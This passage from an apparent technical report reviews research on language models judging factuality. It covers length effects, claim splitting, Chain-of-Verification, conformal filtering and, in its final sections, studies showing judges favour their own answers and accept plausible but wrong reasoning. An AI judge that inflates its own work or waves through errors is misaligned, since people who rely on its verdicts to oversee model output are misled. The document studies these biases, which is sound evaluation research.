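So far, we have assumed that the judge's rates stay fixed as answers get longer. In practice, a model may also miss more errors when it has more text to read.

Domhan and Zhu (2025) tested this with translations in *Same evaluation, more tokens*. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to list the errors in machine translations that human annotators had already marked. The models received the same material as short segments, whole documents and groups of five documents, which averaged 103, 507 and 2,713 tokens respectively, counting both source text and translation. Since the larger pieces were made by joining the smaller ones, the total number of errors didn't change.

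The judges listed considerably fewer errors when they received longer pieces, but this effect largely disappeared when they saw the whole document and assessed one sentence at a time. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, longer pieces also made the ranking of translation systems less accurate. This is good evidence that length itself matters, because the text and its errors stayed the same. The judges could also see the original text, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why they found fewer errors in longer pieces.

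One possible cause is that models have learnt to write short replies and may stop before they have listed every error. In a large collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, 99% of responses were shorter than 516 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's list of errors for a whole document averaged about 300 tokens. When Domhan and Zhu split the same documents into segments and joined the lists, the total was about 1,000 tokens.

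A judge that reports fewer errors in a longer text can be worse at estimating factual precision but slightly better at telling whether every claim is true. Suppose the longer text halves both of the example judge's rates, so that it wrongly doubts 5% of true claims and catches 25% of false ones. Its J also halves, from 0.4 to 0.2, which makes its estimates of factual precision much noisier. But with 30 claims, it now flags 79% of fully true answers and 83% of those with one error. The difference has grown from two points to almost five because the judge raises fewer false alarms.

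The judges in the translation study assessed other systems' translations rather than their own. The errors included clumsy wording and bad grammar as well as changes of meaning, and finding an awkward phrase is a different task from recognizing a wrong birth date. The models are also old, and the study covered only three language pairs.

### Longer answers and longer contexts

A more recent test did not find that judges consistently do worse on longer text. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) introduced LongJudgeBench, six datasets whose texts average about 9,250 tokens. They split each dataset into four equal groups by length and measured how often four judges (Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6) agreed with the reference judgments.

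The judges' accuracy generally fell with length on scientific surveys, long chains of reasoning and one of the two sets of research reports. On the other set of reports, it was highest in the second-shortest group. Accuracy did not decline with length on creative writing, where some judges did better on longer texts, and it showed no consistent pattern on medical reviews.

Most of these datasets have little to do with factuality. The creative writing judges, for example, had to predict which of two pieces people would prefer. Judges assessed correctness only in the dataset of long reasoning, and there they assessed the final answer, not every claim leading to it. Harder problems also tend to need longer reasoning, so the judges may have done worse on the longer texts because the problems were harder.

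Across all the models that Chen and colleagues tested on this dataset, average accuracy rose from 55% to 82% when the judge received a reference answer. So judges that read thousands of tokens could often reach the right verdict if they didn't have to work out the correct answer themselves. A model judging a biography it wrote from memory alone has no reference answer to check against.

A judge can also give a long response a high score even though it doesn't answer the question. One user asked how to simulate an external electric field for a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. A response of about 12,000 tokens covered the software in great detail but included only a few sentences about the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. In another case, a response of about 14,000 tokens confused two of Anthropic's methods for streaming data. The judge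 made the same mistake and gave the response 8.85, while the human score was 5.37. A closer reading would probably not have caught this error, because the judge lacked the information that the two methods were different.

When a model compares two long texts, its verdict can also depend on which one comes first. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of pairs of medical reviews, judges contradicted their earlier preference in 21% to 56% of cases, with GPT-5.2 doing so most often. A developer who compares answers this way should ask in both orders and treat a changed preference as a tie.

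Subramanian's results suggest that some of the newest models handle long input well. He used LongRewardBench, in which a judge chooses between two responses to a task that comes with a long text. The table shows accuracy by input length.

| Judge | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 83.1% | 84.7% | 72.9% | 80.5% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 84.7% | 84.7% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 77.8% |
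| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 79.7% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 73.2% | 66.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 58.5% | 55.6% |
| Number of pairs | 59 | 59 | 48 | 41 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 without reasoning stayed near its overall accuracy of 81% except at 16,000 tokens, where its lower score could easily be chance. The two Claude models did worse at the longest lengths than at the shortest. The last column is very weak evidence, because one pair changes the result by 11 points. The differences between the other columns are also based on only a few dozen pairs each.

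In these tasks, the supplied text was long, but the responses the models judged were not. GPT-5.6's result therefore shows that it can handle a lot of background material when comparing two responses, but not that it can find every error in a long response or recognize its own errors.

None of these three studies tested models on their own text. They make it plausible that length affects self-judgment directly, particularly when the model has to list every error, but they can't show how large the effect is for today's models.

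### When the answer comes with an argument

A long answer also contains text that makes its claims seem plausible. If a wrong date appears in a coherent story about someone's career, a judge that reads the whole story may be more likely to accept the date than if it saw the date alone.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested a version of this. Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions, writing out its reasoning before each short answer, and got 23.2% of them right. Qwen3-8B and other models then judged each answer both with and without the reasoning. The paper reports "overconfidence" as the share of all answers that were wrongly accepted. The table converts the results into the two rates used for the example judge.

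| Judge | True answers accepted: answer only | With reasoning | Errors detected: answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 96% | 50% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 83% | 70% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% | 75% | 55% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% | 56% | 71% | 92% |

The reasoning made Qwen3-8B accept almost everything. In one case, the model placed Green Day's "21 Guns" on the wrong album and, from that, arrived at the wrong name for the woman in the song's video. The rest of the argument was consistent with that mistake, so it read smoothly.

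The stronger judges became more suspicious or changed little. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose the most, from 75.8% to 84.0%, but its J fell from 0.62 to 0.48 because it rejected many more true answers. Its accuracy could still rise because 76.8% of the answers were wrong. A judge that rejected everything would have scored slightly better than Claude did without the reasoning. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and its J rose slightly, from 0.46 to 0.52.

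When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, all of the judges, even the stronger ones, became more likely to accept an answer after seeing the reasoning. Tu, Ni and Bi suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looked plausible even when it was wrong.

They also changed the reasoning without changing the answer. Adding four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, made most judges accept far fewer answers. With the sentences at the beginning, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24% to 1%, although about 45% of the answers in this experiment were right. Putting the same sentences at the end lowered GPT-4o's rate only to 39%. The judges were reacting to how the text read as well as to whether the answer was true.

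In the self-judging test, three Qwen3 models judged their own answers right after writing them, with their reasoning still in the conversation. The table compares these judgments with the ones each model made when it was given the same answers as a separate judge. These results come from a different run, in which Qwen3-8B got 36.6% of the questions right, so they aren't directly comparable with the previous table.

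| Errors detected | Immediately after answering | Separate judge, with reasoning | Separate judge, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 51% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40% | 42% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 26% | 23% |

The models got similar results whether they judged an answer immediately after giving it or judged the same answer and reasoning separately. For these models, the content of the reasoning seems to matter more than whether it is presented as the model's own. This comparison doesn't settle whether models favour their own text in general.

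Hiding the reasoning had a much smaller effect here than in the first experiment. It helped the two smaller models catch more errors, but they also rejected more true answers. As a result, J fell slightly for Qwen3-8B, from 0.35 to 0.31, and rose slightly for Qwen3-14B. For Qwen3-32B, hiding the reasoning made error detection worse. A developer can't assume that a verdict will be more reliable if the model judges the answer in a new conversation, without the text that led up to it.

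## Splitting an answer into parts

A model may catch more errors in a long answer if it judges the answer piece by piece. But splitting introduces errors of its own, and two people who split the same biography differently can get different scores from the same judge.

### Five steps from text to verdict

Here is a short biography of an invented architect:

> Clara Venn was a Canadian architect born in Halifax in 1921. She designed the city's central library, which opened in 1958. It won a national award the following year, and she retired in 1970 because of poor health.

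Suppose the library actually opened in 1961 and won its award in 1962, and that everything else is true.

The first step in having a model check this text in parts is to choose a unit: the paragraph, the sentence or the claim. A simple program can then cut the text into sentences, but extracting claims takes a language model, which rewrites the text. The next step is to restore any context lost in the cut, so that "She designed the city's central library" becomes "Clara Venn designed Halifax's central library". The judge then gives a verdict or a confidence for each part, and a rule combines these into a result for the whole biography.

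The table shows the biography as separate claims, with the confidence that a fairly good judge might give each one.

| Claim | True? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clara Venn was Canadian | Yes | 0.95 |
| Clara Venn was an architect | Yes | 0.95 |
| Clara Venn was born in Halifax | Yes | 0.90 |
| Clara Venn was born in 1921 | Yes | 0.80 |
| Clara Venn designed Halifax's central library | Yes | 0.90 |
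| Halifax's central library opened in 1958 | No | 0.40 |
| Halifax's central library won a national award in 1959 | No | 0.50 |
| Clara Venn retired in 1970 | Yes | 0.70 |
| Clara Venn retired because of poor health | Yes | 0.60 |

If the unit is the paragraph, the judge makes one decision, and the correct verdict is "false". The judge has all the context, including any contradictions between sentences, but the reader learns only that the paragraph contains at least one error. If the unit is the sentence, the correct verdicts are true, false and false. The reader knows which sentences contain errors, and the model's wording is unchanged. But deleting the two false sentences would also delete the true statements that Venn designed the library and retired in 1970. If the unit is the claim, the judge can reject the two wrong dates and keep everything else, but it has to make nine decisions instead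 of one and could wrongly reject any of the true claims.

The number of errors also depends on how the splitter words each claim. "The following year" became 1959 in the table because the text gives 1958 as the opening date. Another splitter might write that the library won an award the year after it opened, which is true. Factual precision would then be 8/9 instead of 7/9, even though the biography is the same.

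### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check its own drafts in this way without access to a search engine. They used Llama 65B, an open Meta model, and gave it worked examples of four steps:

1. Write a draft.
2. Plan questions that would test the facts in the draft. If the draft gives dates for the Mexican-American War, for example, the model asks when the war started and ended.
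3. Answer the questions.
4. Write a revised answer that takes any inconsistencies into account.

They tried several versions of the third step. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft still in view, so it can copy a wrong date from the draft. In the two-step version, it answers the questions from a second prompt that doesn't include the draft. The factored version gives each question its own prompt, so the answers can't influence one another either. The factor+revise version adds a separate comparison of each answer with the draft before the final rewrite.

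The table shows the results for biographies of the people in Min and colleagues' FActScore study. The figures in the last two columns are rough, because they were calculated by multiplying the average score by the average number of claims.

| Version | FActScore | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
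| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

With factor+revise, biographies contained about half as many unsupported claims as the drafts but only about 5% fewer supported ones. This is an impressive result for a model with no outside help, although an automatic checker labeled the claims as supported or unsupported. For people who rarely appear in text, a system with web search still did better.

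The comparison step can also cause false alarms. Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate the step with a draft that dates the US annexation of Texas to 1845 and a check question about when Texas seceded from Mexico. The model answers 1836, and they say the comparison should find an inconsistency. But both dates are right, because the secession and the annexation were different events.

### Smaller questions and a hidden draft

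Chain-of-Verification changes both the size of the unit being judged and whether the judge sees the original draft. Comparing its versions helps to separate the two effects, because the joint version uses smaller questions but keeps the draft in view, while the two-step version also hides the draft.

The researchers tested both on 56 list questions, such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" The share of correct names rose from 17% in the drafts to 29% with the joint version and 36% with the two-step version, so hiding the draft seems to have added to the benefit of asking smaller questions. Giving each question its own prompt, as the factored version does, made little further difference. That version reached 32% on these questions and scored one point higher than the two-step version on a harder set. The gains came mainly from deleting names. The two-step version cut wrong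 names from 2.95 to 0.68 per answer, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

The model answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly, while only 17% of the names in its lists were right. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of splitting, because recalling where a named politician was born is also easier than recalling politicians from a given city. The forward and backward questions in Calderon and colleagues' tests differ in a similar way.

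The form of the question also mattered. On the harder lists, the factored version reached a precision of 22% with open questions but only 19% with questions that stated the claim and asked for a yes or no. In a few examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether the claim was right or wrong. An open question leaves out the claim as well as the draft, so the model has to recall the fact again.

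Domhan and Zhu changed only how much text the judge assesses at a time. To catch the errors that judges missed in long translations (see the previous section), they asked about one sentence at a time while showing the judge the whole document. With this method, called focus sentence prompting, the judge can still work out what a pronoun refers to. The passages it marked as errors in whole documents also overlapped better with those marked by human annotators. Giving the judge five worked examples of about the same length as the text barely helped.

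Fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 43,000 examples of various lengths also kept its error counts stable. The fine-tuned model reported fewer errors in short texts and single documents than the other methods did, but it still ranked translation systems accurately, so a judge that reports more errors isn't necessarily better.

The translation judges didn't write the text they judged, so these results don't show whether a model judging its own answer would repeat its mistakes if it could see the draft. Hiding the draft prevents direct copying, but a phrase like "the following year" then has no clear meaning unless someone has restored the context. In the previous section's tests, hiding the reasoning behind short answers helped some models and hurt others, so a developer should test with the draft both visible and hidden.

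### A confidence score after every sentence

Asking separate questions about every claim is slow. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC* (Long-form Verbalized Confidence), trained models to give a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence as they write the answer. They chose to score sentences because this is more precise than scoring the whole answer, needs no extra step to extract claims, and is easy for people to read. A number is easier for software to use than a phrase such as "I believe".

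The model can write the sentences and scores together (free-form tagging) or score a fixed answer one sentence at a time (iterative tagging). Only iterative tagging allows a fair comparison between methods, because a model that writes its own text may include easier facts.

Training rewards the model for matching its confidence to the sentence's factuality. Ignoring scaling, the reward for a sentence with factuality f and confidence c, both between 0 and 1, is

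f × log(c) + (1 − f) × log(1 − c)

For a false sentence (f = 0), the reward is −0.11 at 10% confidence, −0.69 at 50% and −2.30 at 90%, so a confident mistake is penalized heavily. This part of the reward doesn't penalize the false sentence itself, so the model loses little by writing one that it marks as doubtful.

The researchers used two training methods. With GRPO, the model writes answers with scores and receives rewards for them. With DPO, it is given two copies of the same answer and learns to prefer the one with the fact-checker's scores over the one with random wrong scores. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B when it scored fixed biographies. Rank correlation is 1 if more factual sentences always get higher confidence and 0 if there is no relation.

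| Method | Brier score | Calibration error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model for confidence | 0.212 | 0.253 | 0.11 |
| P(True) | 0.197 | 0.286 | 0.17 |
| LUQ (agreement among several answers) | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| LoVeC, trained on examples only | 0.166 | 0.258 | 0.56 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.085 | 0.042 | 0.65 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 0.090 | 0.073 | 0.66 |

LoVeC ranks sentences about as well as LUQ does. Its main advantages are that it is much better calibrated and faster (20 times faster in a test with Gemma 2 9B). Combining the two raised rank correlation by about five points on average, so they detect partly different errors.

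Training improved the ranking far more than asking an untrained model did, and most of the improvement came from training on examples alone. Obeso and colleagues had found almost no benefit from training Llama models to judge their own sentences. The results may differ because their models judged a sentence only after finishing the whole answer, while LoVeC scores each sentence right after writing it. But the two studies also used different labels and measures. Giving low scores to everything about obscure people can also raise the rank correlation across many biographies.

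To produce the training labels, GPT-4o or a copy of the model being trained compared the sentences with Google search results. DPO still beat LUQ when the copy did the labelling, but the copy could use search results that the model writing the answer didn't have.

LoVeC's score for a sentence that mixes true and false claims is ambiguous in the same way as a percentage for a whole answer. Training it also requires access to the model's weights, so developers can't apply it to a model they can use only through an API.

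### Finding the first wrong step

Boundaries between parts may be more useful if the model creates them while writing. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on reasoning rather than remembered facts. Eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters solved problems in mathematics, science and common sense. In one condition, the models wrote one complete step at a time, and the system numbered the steps. In the other, they wrote ordinary continuous reasoning.

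The researchers then told the model that its answer was wrong and asked it to find the first error. They counted an attempt as a success if the text before the chosen point contained no errors. The success rate was 60% to 80% with separate steps and 30% to 45% with continuous reasoning. When the model restarted from a point before the first error, it was two to four times as likely to reach the right answer as when it restarted from a point after that error.

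These rates depend on the accuracy of their reference labels. Three other models located the first error in each solution, and all three chose the same step only 51% of the time. When they disagreed, the researchers used the earliest step any of them had chosen. A model could also succeed by always choosing the first step, but the larger models' choices clustered around the reference step, which suggests that they were locating errors.

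The models did much worse when they weren't told whether the answer was wrong. With a single check, they flagged 68.3% of wrong answers and accepted 66.9% of right ones. Their attempted corrections then made 10.9% of the initially right answers wrong, and only 6.2% of the initially wrong answers right. Requiring all nine of nine checks to reject an answer protected more right answers, but the models then flagged only 34.7% of the wrong ones. Samanta and colleagues got a net gain by returning to the original answer whenever the process ended without a solution that the model accepted.

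In reasoning, the first error matters most because later steps build on it. Zhao and colleagues found that one mistake in a biography has little effect on most of what follows. A judge of biographies therefore has to look for every error. Numbering the parts as the model writes them is the technique from this work most likely to carry over to biographies.

### What a split can miss

An answer can be false as a whole even when each of its claims is true separately. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph about Dick Hanley that combines facts about an American football figure with facts about a swimmer of the same name. Each fact has support, but no single person fits the whole paragraph. According to the paper, FActScore misses this error because it judges every claim independently. A model that judges isolated claims from memory would miss it too.

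Splitting can also remove the connection between claims. If a splitter turns the end of Venn's biography into "Clara Venn retired in 1970" and "Clara Venn had poor health", the claim that she retired because of poor health goes unchecked. Both parts could be true even if she retired for another reason.

A judge that looks only at what an answer contains can't detect what the answer leaves out. Domhan and Zhu acknowledge that focus sentence prompting can't penalize a translation for skipping an entire sentence. Likewise, a biography can contain only true claims and still mislead through what it omits.

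The splitter sometimes makes mistakes. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual check of 120 split passages. Eleven had problems: five claims had changed in meaning, three passages still contained unsplit claims, two had unclear references and one produced an uninformative claim. Correcting these changed the scores of the affected passages by 0.07 on average, but by only 0.006 across all 120. Splitting errors therefore had little effect on the average score in this sample, but they could still matter to someone reading a single answer.

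Splitting too little causes a different problem. *CREDENCE* (2026) warns that when a claim has three parts, strong evidence for two of them can outweigh the evidence against the third. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found the same tendency among its own errors, where the checker accepted multi-part statements on partial evidence.

Fact-checkers that use documents also need to find the right evidence for each part. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about 0.06 when each part had its own evidence. When each part was given the original claim's evidence instead, splitting gave almost no benefit on the same dataset and lowered the score by 0.07 on another. Irrelevant parts can also do harm. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting numerical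 claims into yes-or-no questions made verification worse, mainly because questions about side issues misdirected the model's reasoning.

### An experiment in which splitting hurt

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, compared checking a text whole with checking it in parts. One of their datasets, FELM, contains ChatGPT responses to questions about world knowledge, averaging 67 tokens. They split the responses into claims using instructions from three earlier studies, then gave each claim and ten search results to a checker. They tried three checkers: GPT-4o-mini, MiniCheck (a smaller model trained for fact-checking) and AlignScore, which was weaker than both. A response counted as supported if its combined score was above 0.5.

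The table shows balanced accuracy for MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini. Balanced accuracy is the average of the acceptance rate on true responses and the error detection rate, so random guessing scores 50%.

| Splitting method | Claims per response | MiniCheck | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 56.8% | 65.3% |
| VeriScore | 5.1 | 59.0% | 67.3% |
| WiCE | 5.4 | 58.8% | 64.4% |
| FActScore | 8.7 | 56.3% | 57.9% |

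With GPT-4o-mini, the finest split cut Youden's J by about half, from 0.31 to 0.16. The difference between the best and worst splitting methods was slightly larger than the difference between GPT-4o-mini and MiniCheck on unsplit responses.

Splitting hurt MiniCheck even more on single statements from Wikipedia, lowering its balanced accuracy from 80.0% to between 71.1% and 76.8%. AlignScore improved slightly on the same statements with two of the three methods. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting makes each judgment easier but adds errors with every extra claim. A weak checker may gain more from the easier judgments than it loses to the errors, while a strong one could often have judged the whole text without splitting.

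One response discussed the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft. The FActScore method produced the claim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which leaves out both the aircraft and what the factor affects. The VeriScore method avoided such vague claims but dropped the sentence about what the aircraft's success would depend on.

Having GPT-4o check the splits for problems like these and rewrite them raised the FActScore method's result with GPT-4o-mini from 57.9% to 67.0%. Most of the loss therefore seems to have come from the original splits rather than from the small size of the units. The same repair added only half a point on a set of political claims.

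Splitting may not be worth the extra computation for strong checkers. The *MiniCheck* paper (2024) found that splitting claims further barely changed GPT-4's accuracy but took two to four times as much computation. Fixed splitting instructions also work poorly across texts that differ in how many facts each sentence contains, according to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025).

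All of these checkers had evidence to read, unlike a model judging from memory. Self-judges are often weak on long answers, so they may gain more from splitting, as the results of Chain-of-Verification suggest. But no experiment here varied only the size of the parts given to a self-judge.

### Combining the judgments

The confidence figures for Clara Venn's biography give different results depending on the rule.

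| Rule | Result | What it estimates or decides |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.74 | The share of claims that are true |
| Minimum | 0.40 | How doubtful the weakest claim is |
| Count of claims below 0.65 | 3 | How many claims to check |
| Removal of claims below 0.65 | 6 claims left, all true | Which claims to keep |

The mean is close to the biography's factual precision of 0.78, but it can hide a serious error. Eight claims at 0.99 and one at 0.05 still average 0.89. The minimum would reveal the weak claim, but one false alarm can give a long and entirely accurate text a low score. Rejecting an answer after a single flag has the same weakness, as the previous section described.

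If the judge's confidence were perfectly calibrated and its errors independent, the probability that the whole biography is true would be the product of the nine figures, or about 5%. The mean is not this probability, and the minimum is only an upper limit on it, since the whole biography can't be more likely to be true than its least likely claim.

Hu and colleagues used the harmonic mean, a compromise that gives extra weight to low scores but doesn't depend entirely on the lowest. It is 0.68 for Venn's biography. A single very low score can still reduce it sharply. With eight claims at 0.9 and one at 0.05, the harmonic mean is 0.31, so one badly split claim would be enough to mark the whole response as unsupported.

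When the checker gives labels instead of scores, the usual rule resembles taking the minimum. *CREDENCE* describes a version with three labels. The whole claim is refuted if any part is refuted. If no part is refuted but at least one lacks enough evidence, the whole claim lacks enough evidence. The claim is supported only if every part is supported.

Unlike the other rules, removing doubtful claims changes the answer. A judge that can't certify a long biography can still help produce a shorter one that is more likely to be free of errors. In the example, removing the three claims below 0.65 eliminates both errors but also removes the true claim about Venn's health.

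### Removing claims with a statistical guarantee

The threshold of 0.65 was arbitrary. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set the threshold so that the remaining text is entirely correct with a chosen probability, such as 80%. They use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns scores of any quality into guarantees by testing them on labelled examples.

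They start with n answers whose claims people have already checked. For each answer, they find its safe threshold, the lowest score at which deleting every claim below it leaves only true claims, and at which any stricter threshold does too. For Venn's biography, that is just above 0.50. They then sort the n safe thresholds from lowest to highest and use the one in position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

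where α is the acceptable chance of an error. With 25 labelled answers and an α of 0.2, k is 26 × 0.8 = 20.8, which rounds up to 21. The method deletes every claim in a new answer that scores below the 21st threshold.

This works because a new answer's safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 26 positions among the 25 old ones, as long as the answers are of the same kind. The chance that it is no higher than the 21st is therefore at least 21/26, or about 81%.

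Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 inputs from each of three datasets. They scored claims mainly by how often each appeared in five more answers from the model, and used GPT-4's stated confidence to break ties. On biographies, the share of fully correct answers rose from about 25% to about 80%, while the answers kept around half of their claims. On ordinary search questions, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 points. On mathematics problems, removing a tenth had a similar effect.

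Filtering makes answers less detailed. GPT-4 originally described Zamfir Ralli-Arbore as a historian, a member of the National Liberal Party and an opponent of Soviet policies. The filtered version describes him only as a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia who was born in 1848 and died in 1933.

The guarantee holds even if the scores are random, because worse scores just mean that more claims have to be deleted. It is therefore no evidence that a model can judge its own claims. Suppose an answer contains 30 claims, three of them false. If we choose which claims to keep at random, we can keep only two and still have at least an 80% chance that all of them are true. Keeping half of the claims in GPT-4's biographies therefore shows that its scores were informative, although most of the information came from agreement among repeated answers rather than direct self-judgment.

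The guarantee also has several conditions:

- The labelled answers and the new ones must be exchangeable, which in practice means that they come from the same model and the same mix of prompts. A threshold chosen on famous people may fail on obscure ones.
- The probability is an average over answers and over possible sets of labelled examples. An 80% guarantee could mean 95% for famous people and 65% for obscure ones, if both are equally common. The success rate also varied by about nine percentage points (one standard deviation) between sets of labelled examples.
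- "Correct" means correct according to the labels. The researchers checked facts with Google and also accepted subjective statements.
- Joining the remaining claims into a text must not add or remove any claims, and the text must be true whenever each of its claims is true. A paragraph that mixes up two people called Dick Hanley violates this condition.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out that the original method judges each claim independently, and extends that method to reasoning. In a proof, deleting a doubtful step can leave a later step that is true but no longer follows from the remaining steps.

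## When the author and the grader are the same model

Every method that splits an answer into parts and filters them depends on the accuracy of each judgment. When a model grades its own answer, those judgments may fail exactly where the answer is false. People often confuse two reasons for this. In shared error, the judge lacks the same fact as the author or also has it wrong. In self-preference, the judge rates its own text higher than it deserves.

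### One false date, two explanations

Suppose Halifax planned to open its central library in 1958 but opened it in 1961, and a model learnt from old articles that it opened in 1958. The model writes 1958 in Clara Venn's biography and confirms the date when asked. It would confirm the same date in a journalist's biography of Venn, so it isn't favouring its own writing. Hiding the draft or starting a new conversation won't help, because the mistake is in what the model learnt. A model from another company may repeat the mistake if it learnt from the same articles.

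Now suppose the model wrote 1958 by a slip. It can recall 1961 when asked directly, and it rejects 1958 in another model's biography, but it shows self-preference by accepting 1958 in its own biography because the prose is familiar. Since the judge can recall the right date, it may notice the error if it sees the claim without the surrounding text. A researcher can distinguish the two cases by putting the same false claim into the judge's own text and into someone else's.

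Shared errors also limit how much repeated questioning can help. Suppose the example judge always accepts 8 of the 20 false claims in its own text because it learned those facts wrong, and rejects half of the other 12. Its error detection rate drops from 50% to 30%, and its Youden's J falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If we ask three times and reject a claim after any "false", and the answers are otherwise independent, the detection rate rises to about 53%, but the false alarm rate rises from 10% to 27%. The judge can catch at most the other 12 errors, or 60%, however many times we ask.

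### A high score for one's own answer

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. To account for this, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a model picks its own answer from a pair, then subtracts how often the combined verdict of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) favours that same answer. The difference is called the DBG score, and a positive score indicates self-preference.

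The table shows four results for helpfulness on general instructions. The Llama 3.1 70B row follows from the Qwen2.5-72B comparison because the two models judged the same pairs.

| Judge | Opponent | Picks its own answer | Outside verdict favours it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 92.4% | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Llama 3.1 70B | 53.8% | 49.0% | +4.8 |
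| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.1 70B | 52.3% | 54.5% | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 50.0% | 45.5% | +4.5 |

QwQ picked its own answer almost every time, which was close to how often it should have. Llama picked its own answer only half the time, but that was still more often than it should have.

However, the score has a ceiling that depends on how often a model's answers deserve to win. If they deserve to win 92.4% of comparisons, bias can add at most 7.6 points, but if they deserve to win 10%, it can add up to 90. This complicates the finding that larger models are less biased. Qwen2.5 models had a DBG score of 41.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 at 14 billion, but the smallest model also had the most room to overrate its answers against those of a 70-billion-parameter opponent.

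Some of the bias comes from style. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the same "attractive" style, the DBG score of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The remaining bias may come from the content of the answers.

Chen and colleagues also tested truthfulness, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Some models again favoured their own answers, and larger models again tended to have DBG scores closer to zero. But the outside judges were language models too. In a check on 100 helpfulness comparisons, they gave almost the same overall win rate as human annotators (66% against 63%) but agreed with them on only 74% of the individual pairs. If the outside judges and the model under test both rate the same popular myth as true, the DBG score can't detect the error.

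### Allowing for a lenient judge

Human scores avoid this problem but introduce another, because a judge may be more generous than people are to everyone. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate generosity from self-preference with a regression:

judge's score = a + δ + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family + η + error

Here a is a constant, δ is the judge's general leniency, and β is how strongly its scores follow the human ones. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ is the self-bias. "Family" is 1 if a different model from the same family wrote it, and η adjusts for the quality being scored, such as conciseness. In the paper's simplest illustration, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. The judge then gives an answer with a human score of 0.5 a score of 0.65 if it wrote the answer itself and 0.40 if another model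 did.

The researchers collected 5,364 answers from nine models to 596 prompts. Three people scored each answer on six qualities, and the nine models scored them too. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human scores would predict. Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores, mainly for faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude models also favoured other models from their own families. These effects were small, but a bias of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 was about as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

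Of the six qualities, "logical correctness" was the closest to factuality. It covers both whether an answer is accurate and whether it addresses the question. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed more self-bias on it than on other qualities.

Imprecise human scores could exaggerate these results. If people give nearly every answer top marks, their scores miss part of a strong model's real advantage, and a judge that recognizes the advantage will seem biased. This explanation would fit GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the strongest models in the study, and also Llama 3 8B, one of the weakest. It fits GPT-3.5 Turbo less well, and the bias of the two strong models remained statistically significant after the researchers removed the two weakest models' answers.

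### Control judges

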